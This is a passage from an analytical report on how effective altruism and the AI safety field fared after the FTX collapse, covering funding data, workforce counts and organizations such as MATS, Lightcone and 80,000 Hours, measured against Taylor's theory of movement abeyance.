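Moss thought the term "effective altruism" might have become tarnished and that people might do better without it, but those who avoided it also gave up the advantage of a single established name and had to explain each project separately. The Centre wanted a communications team of seven by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because some candidates were nervous about the brand. One applicant told the Centre that she had been reluctant to put EA on her résumé until she read an April Fools' post making fun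 of people who call themselves "EA-adjacent".

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known case. eNCA describes him as a key figure in EA's early days who now keeps his distance from it. Some people like this have changed their minds or never belonged, so it would be wrong to count them all as secret members. But some of EA's apparent losses benefited AI safety. EA participation figures leave out people who kept the goals but dropped the name. They may also leave out students who moved from EA groups to AI safety groups, and people who found AI work through 80,000 Hours after it made AI its main focus in 2025.

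The Centre believes that members are now more willing to use the name, although its evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Trump administration's attacks on EA in autumn 2026 have tested that willingness. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that much of the movement "isn't speaking up". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired EA, spoke up in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), which cites a report in *The Economist* that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. This is encouraging for EA, but people who know its tenets are not typical of the public, and many probably learned about EA because they were already sympathetic.

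### The five characteristics

EA matches Taylor's description of an abeyance structure only in part. The clearest match is purposive commitment, which lasts even when success is unlikely. Members were angry with their leaders but mostly kept their principles, and few of those who answered the surveys had stopped giving or working. EA kept much of its existing commitment through 2023, but the fall in pledges shows that it struggled to find new people willing to commit.

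Temporality, the retention of members over a long period, is harder to find. The National Woman's Party's headquarters depended on the same women for decades, whereas the Centre for Effective Altruism grew quickly through new hires. It began 2024 with 34 staff, hired more than 20 people that year and another 38 in 2025, and ended 2025 with 66. Thirteen of the 2025 hires transferred from related organizations. Many leading members of the community have been involved since EA began, but the Centre's staff was largely new by 2026. Moss also noted that longer-serving members tended to be less satisfied, and that this had been true before FTX.

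EA did not become more exclusive in order to survive. EA Global selects its attendees, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* explains, but it also did so before the FTX collapse. After the December 2022 survey, one commenter expected EA to shrink toward its most committed members and those most concerned with the long-term future, because they were the least inclined to demand change. Another thought the survey was too vague to support this. The Centre later decided to hold more introductory events and advertise more, unlike Alice Paul's circle, which had kept itself exclusive.

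Before FTX fell, a charity called Effective Ventures was the legal home of the Centre, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and several smaller projects. Afterwards its projects left to become independent, which made the community less centralized, although EA Funds' move into the Centre had the opposite effect. By early 2026 only the Centre remained in Effective Ventures, and it planned to leave in the first half of that year. When a reader asked why it would leave a charity it would have to itself, the Centre replied that the old structure was unnecessarily complex and required, among other things, one chief executive in Britain and another in the United States.

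Taylor would expect a movement in trouble to concentrate its resources, but the breakup dispersed them. It also made a lawsuit or scandal at one organization less likely to threaten the others. Meanwhile, the Centre took over EA Funds and claimed a larger role in what it calls "stewardship" of the community, which Robinson and Howie distinguish from ownership. Most of the money still came from a single foundation, which Robinson and Howie consider one of the greatest risks to EA. Nobody gained the kind of authority that Paul had. Around the end of 2023, 41 percent of members agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership", though Moss warned that the question was somewhat leading. In late 2026, EA still had no single leader or spokesperson.

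The community's culture survived, but people became less willing to claim membership. The conferences, the Forum and the pledge all continued, and they gave members regular reasons to meet and a common way to talk about doing good. One attendee in New York told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If many members feel that way, the community may be preserving its ideas and networks better than its collective identity, which Taylor considered just as important.

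### Smaller and shorter than the party's decline

The National Woman's Party lost about two-thirds of its members in the seven years after the war. The comparable losses in EA are a fifth of the donors to EA Funds, a few percent of the newsletter's readers, and the moderate declines the Centre reported for its programs. The 70 percent fall in Giving What We Can pledges is not comparable, because the party's figure counts the people who were still members. No total membership figure exists for EA, and all of these counts miss people who quietly left. Still, nothing suggests that the community lost close to two-thirds of its active members.

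EA's decline was also much shorter. The party waited almost twenty years after the war for the vote on Title VII, or more than forty counting from 1920. EA declined for about two years and was growing in the third. Taylor explains how activists stay together when they have no prospect of success for most of their working lives, and EA's decline was too short to test whether its members would do that. A rich foundation can fund an organization through two bad years even if hardly anyone in it is devoted to the cause.

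## AI safety funding after FTX

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was already AI safety's main donor before FTX's money arrived, and its funding was independent of FTX. The collapse removed a donor that had promised a great deal of money but had only begun to pay it.

### What the Future Fund promised and paid

In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps $1 billion. Four months after the launch, Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. The fund had given more to preventing and recovering from biological catastrophes ($30 million) and to effective altruism itself ($34 million).

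Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. These were more than 100 outsiders who each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give to people and projects they knew about. An open call for applications produced another 15 grants, so the fund's own staff found hardly any. The fund usually approved regrants within 72 hours. Some were as small as $37,500 to support one person's research. Among the largest was $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model.

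At that pace the fund would have given AI about $60 million a year, roughly a third of what Open Philanthropy committed in 2024. People in the field had reason to expect more, because the regrantors had over $100 million to use by October and had spent only $31 million by mid-June. When the fund's staff resigned in November, they wrote that it would be unable to honor "many committed grants" (Fortune, 2022). The June figures leave out the fund's last months, so they can't show exactly how much AI safety lost.

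### What the bankruptcy estate took back

The people winding up a bankrupt company can demand back money it gave away shortly before it failed, so a charity may have to repay a gift it has already spent. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. This was more than the Future Fund had granted to all AI projects by June of that year.

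Lightcone Infrastructure had a harder time. The small Berkeley organization runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish, and a conference campus called Lighthaven. Its head, Oliver Habryka, explained its dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate in comments on the EA Forum. Lightcone had received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent almost all of it by the time of the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy declined Habryka's request for money to return to FTX's creditors. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, most of what it had. The estate rejected the offer, made no counteroffer, and sued.

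Lightcone eventually returned around half of its FTX money and spent another 15 percent of it on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, contributed $1.7 million to help settle this debt from 2022, much of it as an advance on future funding. Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of Lightcone's regular supporters, and would pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million.

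### Counting the money since 2021

The Future Fund's disappearance should show up in the field's yearly funding totals, but these are hard to establish. In *Historical EA funding data*, a 2025 EA Forum post, Jacco added up published grants and first concluded that EA grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Readers soon found problems with the count. Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and others never, so its public database seemed to be missing as much as half of its 2025 grants for catastrophic risks. Jacco had estimated GiveWell's annual total by doubling its grants from the first six months, and the result was about $155 million below what GiveWell expected to grant. The count also left out Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which direct money from wealthy donors.

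Jacco withdrew the conclusion that funding had declined, because the decline disappeared once the missing money was added. The corrected figures can't prove growth since 2022 either, because they include some funders and unpublished grants only for 2024 and 2025.

That count covers every EA cause. The table below shows funding for AI safety alone, in millions of dollars, from the foundation and from two smaller funds that helped build the field. "Gap" means there is no AI total comparable with the later ones.

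| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2022 and 2023 | Gap | Gap | 12.2 for all causes, January 2022 to April 2023 |
| 2024 | 168 | 13.2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 | About 3 a year in 2025 or 2026 |
| 2026, expected | Over 1,000 | 30 | See 2025 |

The first column comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which gives totals from 2024 onward for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported the Long-Term Future Fund's payments for 2022 and early 2023. The two funds' 2024 figures come from a table posted with *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* on LessWrong, and their later figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that is partly guesswork.

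Jacco's readers were right to distrust published grants. The LessWrong table lists only $63.6 million in AI safety funding from Open Philanthropy for 2024, about 38 percent of the foundation's own figure. Some of the difference may come from different definitions of AI safety. But if a count of public grants can miss that much, it can't detect modest changes. One reader calculated from Jacco's original data that grants for long-term risks fell by 13 percent between 2022 and 2024, a drop well within the possible error.

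The yearly figures are also commitments, so a three-year grant counts in full in the year the foundation makes it. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, as when Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants. None of this could produce the doubling in Coefficient's own figures between 2024 and 2025. AI safety funding was clearly growing fast by 2025, but it is still uncertain whether it fell in 2023.

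### The largest funder's share

Dividing Coefficient's money by the total for all listed funders gives its share of the field's grants.

| Year | Coefficient, $ millions | All listed funders, $ millions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, published grants only | 63.6 | 111.2 | 57% |
| 2024, with Coefficient's own total | 168 | 216 | 78% |
| 2025 | 400 | About 550 | 72% |
| 2026, expected | 1,000 | About 1,790 | 56% |

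Coefficient supplied around three-quarters of the grants in 2024 and 2025. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $400 million, includes a second fund for catastrophic risks. Counting only Coefficient's own $351 million, its share that year would be about 70 percent. The 2024 list is broader than the later ones because it includes a government program and grants from AI companies. Coefficient is giving far more in 2026, but its share should fall because Longview expects to direct about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation has begun to give.

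Individual organizations can depend on Coefficient even more heavily than the field does. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI listed Schmidt Sciences and the SFF among its main supporters. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a September 2025 Open Philanthropy grant of $28.7 million over three years, so the other funders can't have supplied much of the total.

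Such concentrated funding has drawn political criticism. In Fortune (2025), the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of EA donors, and named Moskovitz's organization as "by far" the largest. This is broadly consistent with the numbers, though having the same funder doesn't prove that the groups are following a common plan.

### How one donor steadies a field

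A donor like Coefficient protects its grantees from public opinion. A research group with a three-year foundation grant did not need public approval, even after the FTX scandal. Wealthy benefactors protected the National Woman's Party in the same way. A large foundation can also keep specialist staff who can judge proposals quickly, which many small donors would struggle to do.

Whether the foundation Good Ventures keeps giving still depends on Tuna and Moskovitz, who fund it. Coefficient has tried to rely less on them. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it reported directing over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and more than doubling the amount that came from other donors. But in mid-2026 it still got most of its money from the couple, so if they had changed their minds, the damage to AI safety could have been greater than from the loss of FTX.

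### What the donor would not fund

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including efforts to build up the rationality community, the group around LessWrong that took up AI risk before most other people. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a December 2024 post, it also stopped funding Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems might be sentient, and outreach to high school students. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock complained that Good Ventures had given little public explanation beyond saying it was overstretched.

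Lightcone was among those affected. In its appeal, it attributed the decision to the "unacceptable reputational costs" that some projects might have for Moskovitz, and said that most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. Lightcone was asking for donations, so it had an interest in presenting the decision as unrelated to its own merits. Still, a donor can refuse to fund a grant that a foundation's staff recommend, and Lightcone had no comparable foundation to turn to.

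Lightcone Infrastructure roughly estimated that it had lost about five-sixths of its former funding by late 2024. FTX and Open Philanthropy had each provided about a third, and repaying Tallinn would take half of the remaining third. Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. Private donors kept it open, including the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each in 2023. A year after its first appeal, Lightcone still relied on individual donors and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

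Lightcone survived, and in 2026 Habryka announced a new grant program, Lightcone Commons. The initial money came from Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and, surprisingly, Moskovitz. Moskovitz was funding a program that Lightcone runs rather than Lightcone itself, but his contribution suggests that his break with Lightcone was less complete than it had looked two years earlier.

### Fewer small grants

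Independent researchers who needed small grants lost one source of funding when FTX collapsed in 2022, and another later shrank. The first was the Future Fund's regranting program, which had made 110 grants of less than $50,000 before the collapse. The second was the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, which gives mostly to individuals and new projects. It made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000.

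*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy were trying to become more independent of each other during 2023. Four new funders together committed $8.5 to $9.7 million that year, but existing donors might have given some of that money anyway. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* describes its 2025 merger with EA Funds as groundwork for diversifying EA's funding. The Long-Term Future Fund made about $4 million in AI grants in 2024. By mid-2026, a bulletin described the fund as being in a "transitional period", with possible delays and no payout report for a long time.

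Manifund, an online platform founded in 2023, took over some of this work and also uses regrantors. In 2025 it made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each, while Coefficient's 226 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million. Large organizations were therefore much better placed to get funding than a graduate student who wanted three months to try an idea, a difference that the dollar totals hide. If abeyance partly means keeping people active until conditions improve, small grants matter more than their share of the budget suggests.

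### Centralization without command

Taylor's concept of centralization fits AI safety funding well. The field was already centralized before 2022, and losing a major rival donor must have made it more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Centralization seems to have had the effect Taylor expected, since organizations could plan and hire through the years when EA was in disgrace.

Alice Paul, however, ran the organization she held together. Coefficient funds many separate organizations, which disagree about policy and can look for other donors. It has great power over which groups exist but much less over their daily work.

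Taylor's criterion of exclusiveness fits Good Ventures poorly. The foundation gave the field most of its money, but it cut off some of the people who had been committed to AI safety the longest and who might have preserved the older community's culture. Lightcone is closer to Taylor's description. It had added about one person a year, reaching seven core staff by late 2024, and it survived because people who had known it for years were willing to fund it.

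### Does EA mainly fund itself?

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that EA's money now mostly supports an insular community around the technology industry. Coefficient granted roughly $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. Davis thinks this violates EA's own tests for choosing causes. He argues that AI safety may not be tractable, since nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and that it is hard to call neglected when Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars. In his view, the money's reliable effect is to pay for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that employ effective altruists.

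Davis's numbers come from a website that collects funders' published grants, introduced in *EA Grants Database*. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, so the numbers leave out at least $160 million. The comparison would still hold if all $160 million had gone to global health, bringing its total to about $310 million.

Defenders of EA can correctly say that global health has received more than AI overall, once donors other than Coefficient are included, but it may no longer receive more every year. By Jacco's reading of GiveWell's reports, GiveWell raises around $300 million a year for global health from those other donors, which is more than the $216 million that the adjusted list gives for AI safety in 2024. The order probably reversed in 2025, with $500 to $550 million for AI safety and some $450 million for global health from Coefficient and GiveWell's other donors together. Global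 health is also gaining in 2026, when Coefficient plans to give about $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities, according to The Next Web, though Coefficient calls this a one-off surge.

Neither set of totals is a good test of the accusation, because money for AI safety doesn't always go to effective altruists. A grant to a university laboratory and a grant for an EA retreat can appear under the same heading. Some of the new money goes to outsiders. For example, Coefficient is providing $10 million to help a Fields Medal winner start an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

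The Future Fund is better evidence for Davis. By June 2022 it had given 26 percent of its money to effective altruism as a cause and 15 percent to AI. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview. Longview's listed advisers included Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, who also advised the fund. Donors often fund people they know and trust, but this can leave a community judging its own work.

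*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises a related worry from inside the movement. EA encouraged people to join AI companies, some of them became rich, and their donations now reach groups that evaluate those companies. The essay argues that EA, though good at asking whether a group is cost-effective, may be bad at asking whether donors' interests have shaped its definition of cost-effectiveness. This matters more for AI safety than how much money global health receives, because a field funded mostly by AI company shareholders could keep growing while becoming less willing to oppose those companies.

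### Money that did not come from EA

The share of money from outside the core gives a rough measure of how much the field depended on it. For 2024, the LessWrong table lists $10 million from a US National Science Foundation program, $9.9 million from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and $3 million from the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies had set up. These made up 21 percent of the published grants, or 11 percent using Coefficient's own total. Open Philanthropy was a partner in the government program, so even that program was not fully independent of the core.

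These lists omit the largest spenders outside EA. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the team that became its AI Security Institute, and AI companies pay their safety researchers from their ordinary budgets. Neither needed EA's money or approval to continue, although both hired people from its networks.

Outside grantmakers are becoming more important too. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025 and plans to double that in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 but is expected to spend $250 million in 2026 on a program that covers AI safety along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Most of this money comes too late to explain how the field got through 2023 and 2024. Most of it also comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on its large stake in OpenAI, a company that many safety researchers want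 to scrutinize.

If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2024, researchers at AI companies and government institutes could have carried on, but nonprofits would have had only about $48 million from everyone else on that year's list, less than a quarter of the total. The organizations that depended on a small core were therefore mainly the independent ones, which are also best placed to criticize companies and governments.

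## AI safety research and training organizations

AI safety seems to have grown after the FTX collapse, whereas a movement has to shrink before it can be in abeyance. By the best available counts, the number of people working full-time on AI safety more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, although participation in effective altruism fell or stalled for two of those years.

### Counting workers and organizations

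Stephen McAleese, who writes on LessWrong and the EA Forum, estimated the size of the AI safety field before and after the FTX collapse, counting in full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which appeared shortly before FTX failed, put about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, mainly governance and policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the figures to about 600 and 500.

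For the later count, McAleese searched for organizations, partly with an AI research tool, and looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profile and publications. McAleese then made an "intuitive guess" at the number for each organization. Readers thought some guesses were too high and others too low. McAleese estimated 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list. An academic said that many university researchers do safety work without calling it that. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the real number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

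The two counts also differ in scope. The 2022 figure for technical research included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, while the 2025 figure covers only organizations. Technical staff at organizations therefore probably more than doubled. The fivefold growth outside technical research is much less certain, because it depends on which institutes the counts include. The European AI Office accounts for 50 of the 500 people counted in 2025, and one reader of the 2022 post thought 55 was a better figure for 2022 than 100.

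McAleese's old model, which extended the trend from before the FTX collapse, predicted 484 technical workers in 2025. The new count was 604. Some of the difference comes from organizations that the first search had missed, but nothing suggests that growth fell below its earlier trend.

These figures can't show whether growth paused in 2023, because McAleese used each organization's current staff count for every year since it began. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. Founding dates are more useful, so the table sorts the organizations listed in the first version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by the year they began.

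| Year | New technical organizations | New policy, governance and advocacy organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 10 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

Four fewer technical organizations started in 2023 than in 2022. The loss of the Future Fund, which had paid for many new projects, may be the reason, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The list of technical organizations may also omit groups that started and folded before 2025. Even so, the 30 technical organizations that began in 2023 or later employed about 40 percent of the field's technical workers by 2025. Only three organizations on the list had stopped, all in 2024. They included the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research center, which Oxford University closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had given up most of its research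 for advocacy.

The AI safety field shrank relative to the AI industry. The number of technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year in McAleese's model, while one reader estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

The field could grow while EA was in disgrace largely because of when FTX failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and hundreds of millions of people could soon see what AI was able to do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that a pause would not be enough. In May another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left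 Google to speak freely about the dangers. Both scientists then joined the company heads in signing the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

These warnings depended in part on the older movement. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, had received money from EA donors. But Hinton and Bengio had earned their authority outside the movement, so the public could take the warnings seriously without an opinion about EA.

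Governments then began hiring in the field. Britain turned its AI taskforce into a permanent safety institute in November 2023, and the Biden administration announced an American one the same month. By McAleese's count, the British institute had 75 safety workers in 2025, more than any other organization on the two lists.

In its late-2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that many measures of activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023. It attributed this to ChatGPT, the *TIME* article and an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, and said that FTX's collapse had reduced traffic. If FTX had failed in 2020, the field might have waited two years for an audience of this size, and it would have been much easier to see whether a core group could hold the field together.

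### MATS

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced ones for about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. It began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale program. Later cohorts were much larger.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
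| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

The 2025 numbers come from MATS's *Summer 2025*, and the 2026 numbers from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*. In 2026, MATS also added an autumn program, its third cohort of the year, with a new track for people who want to start organizations or build the field (MATS, 2026).

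In its review of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS said it lacked the money to admit as many people as its mentors wanted. It had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after former fellows said they would have come for less, and the saving paid for about 18 more places. It could afford coding tests for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants. Fellows reported that most obstacles to a career in the field had become smaller by the end of the program, but funding had become a bigger one. One would expect this after the loss of the Future Fund, which had given many small grants to individuals, though MATS didn't draw the connection.

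The shortage didn't last. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* records $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy for the program in June 2023. MATS became an independent charity the next year, and Siviq, a website of nonprofit tax data, gives its 2024 revenue as $6.3 million and its expenses as $2.9 million. The expenses understate the program's cost because a separate charity, AI Safety Support, paid the stipends. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, that charity received another $2.4 million for the 2024 cohorts. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists donations totaling $20.9 million for 2025, with 96 percent of the money coming from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. In November 2026 the MATS website had about 70 staff biographies.

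By 2026 MATS had supported more than 500 researchers, who had written over 160 papers. MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni work on AI safety or security and about 10 percent have helped found an organization or research team. The best known of these organizations is Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behavior. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, quoted Apollo's chief executive in a fundraising comment as saying that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

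MATS has an obvious interest in these figures, and some of its alumni would have entered the field anyway. In the 2023–24 cohort, 37 percent of fellows said that without the program they would have spent that winter on alignment research, and most of those expected to do it without a mentor. Another 21 percent said they would have worked on something else at a technology company. MATS therefore probably improved the research of a good part of each cohort or got them into the field sooner, and it may have determined whether the others entered the field at all.

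MATS contributed most to two of Taylor's three functions, networks and repertoire. Fellows learned how to do the work from practicing safety researchers, and alumni say that the friends and colleagues they met had the largest effect on them years later. MATS's effect on collective identity is less clear, because many recruits had no earlier connection to the movement and ten weeks is a short time to form one.

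### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone, the organization that FTX's bankruptcy hurt most, did more for the older community's identity with much less money. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2022 and early 2023 it ran shared offices in Berkeley, maintained LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and built the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to choose its grants. It then closed the offices and renovated an old inn to create the Lighthaven campus. MATS, which trained newcomers, used the whole campus for its winter 2023–24 program.

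Lighthaven has been a much lighter burden for its movement to maintain than Belmont House, which took up most of the National Woman's Party's resources. This depends on enough groups being able to afford to rent Lighthaven. The campus cost about $3.6 million to run in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million from clients who rented it. Lightcone Infrastructure covered the rest from donations and spent another $1.7 million on LessWrong and its other projects. It also had to pay $1 million of interest left over from 2024. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* mentions more than 35 programs and large events at Lighthaven in a year.

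LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in 2024, and about 65 percent more visits. The number of new posts and comments is a worse measure of the site's health, because submissions more than tripled and many were AI-generated text that broke its rules. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that received more than 9 million views in 2025. Lightcone claims about 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's influence. That share seems high for designing the website, though other groups later asked Lightcone for similar sites.

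LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also preserved part of the field's repertoire. Lightcone says that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the subject from public material, and needed 200 hours or personal conversations with a few researchers, but that by 2020 it took only 20 to 30 hours of reading to get started. The National Woman's Party relied on aging lobbyists to remember what it knew about Congress, whereas much of what AI safety researchers knew was online and would have remained available even if half of them had quit.

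### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours brought people into AI safety while the Centre for Effective Altruism had stopped trying to grow. For years before FTX failed, it had ranked AI among the most important problems on its website and podcast and through its job board and career advisers. In spring 2025 it decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) go well. It thought such AI might appear by 2030. It kept its older articles on other problems online, but devoted most of its new work to AI and started a video channel about it.

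The career of one research manager at MATS shows how slowly this kind of recruitment can work. He found AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics doctorate, and left in early 2018 to become a software engineer. A survey in 2020 would have counted him as having dropped out of AI safety. He took an introductory course in the field in 2024, became a MATS fellow under Apollo's chief executive, who was also a MATS alumnus, and then joined the MATS staff.

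80,000 Hours mainly helped maintain the movement's network by telling people which organizations existed and which were hiring. Its articles also passed on part of the repertoire by explaining what different jobs in the field involve. It did less for collective identity after 2025. Earlier readers had come across AI as one of several causes within effective altruism (EA), while its new audience could take up AI safety without hearing much about the other causes. The decision to focus on AI therefore strengthened AI safety but somewhat weakened EA, which lost one of its main sources of new members.

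### Students who chose AI safety

Some students were already choosing AI safety programs over EA ones. In February 2024, Leong's *How Well Are University Groups Doing Post-FTX?* asked EA Forum readers what they had seen. James Herbert, who runs Effective Altruism Netherlands, replied that about 291 people had completed introductory EA courses at Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023. Organizers had told him there was far less interest in EA programs but "a lot of interest" in those on AI safety. Another post, *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, also describes relatively high engagement in Dutch AI safety groups but gives no attendance figures.

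The 27 percent fall began from an unusual peak. *Updates from the Dutch EA Community* reports that the number of Dutch university groups rose from 1 to 13 in 2022, after the national organization hired two full-time community builders. Completions of introductory programs nationwide rose from 45 to about 400, so some decline was likely afterward. Leong thought groups in Sydney were struggling mostly because fewer students came to campus after the pandemic. The Dutch decline alone is therefore weak evidence of an FTX effect. The contrast with AI safety is stronger evidence, because a general loss of interest in student societies should have hurt both EA and AI safety groups.

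EA's own institutions helped build AI safety groups that students could join instead of EA groups. Kairos, a spin-out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has supported university AI safety groups since mid-2024. Its program for student organizers grew from 15 participants a semester to more than 100. In mid-2026 its part-time research program, SPAR, received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, although a larger share of them were weak. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced $50 million for the next two years from Coefficient Giving, which had also funded EA groups. It had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs in the field after its programs.

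### Three explanations for the growth

One explanation is that the core kept the field going. The strongest evidence is funding, since MATS and Kairos could hardly have expanded as they did without Coefficient. Lighthaven, 80,000 Hours and many of the mentors also belonged to the core. But the core's training programs account directly for only part of the new jobs. Three organizations that MATS alumni founded (Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex) had 29 of the roughly 243 workers at the technical organizations that began in 2023 or later. Alumni also took jobs at other organizations, so the program's full contribution must be larger, though nobody has measured it.

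The backgrounds of newer staff suggest instead that the field outgrew EA. Of the 70 or so biographies on the MATS website, only seven mention effective altruism or 80,000 Hours, while ten mention courses from the training organization BlueDot Impact. One person changed careers after reading *AI 2027*, and another after hearing Hinton speak at a Nobel event in 2024. The staff also include a former analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a former diplomat and a marine scientist. However, people can leave out of a short biography any affiliation that might embarrass them. BlueDot also grew out of a course that an EA group in Cambridge started, so some of these people came through EA networks, perhaps without knowing it.

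Company and government teams might have sustained the field anyway, since they had their own budgets and reasons to exist. Companies need models that follow instructions, and governments aware of Hinton's warnings want those models tested. But in McAleese's first tables, these teams make up only 22 percent of safety workers, with about 110 at the large AI developers and about 136 in governments. Readers thought the company figures were far too low, but tripling them would raise the combined share to only about a third.

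Company and government safety teams weren't independent of the core, however. Anthropic has the largest company team on the technical list, and its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. The US AI Safety Institute chose Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, as its head of AI safety. Company teams can also disappear quickly. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 20 people in 2023, and the company dissolved it in May 2024 after both team leaders left. Companies and governments would probably have built safety teams without the core, but they would have had fewer experienced people to hire.

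The second explanation best fits recruitment, since AI safety could increasingly attract people without EA's help. But many of the places where those people trained and worked still depended on EA's largest donor, which fits the first explanation. Neither finding fits abeyance well. An abeyance structure shelters activists when there is little for them to do, but MATS turned away 85 percent of its applicants in the winter after Bankman-Fried's conviction.

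## AI safety policy groups in the United States, 2023 to mid-2026

AI safety policy groups had a harder time after FTX collapsed than AI safety researchers did. The policy groups' opponents objected to regulating AI for safety, not just to effective altruism (EA), so these groups came closest to facing the hostile environment that Taylor's theory requires.

### How the opposition grew

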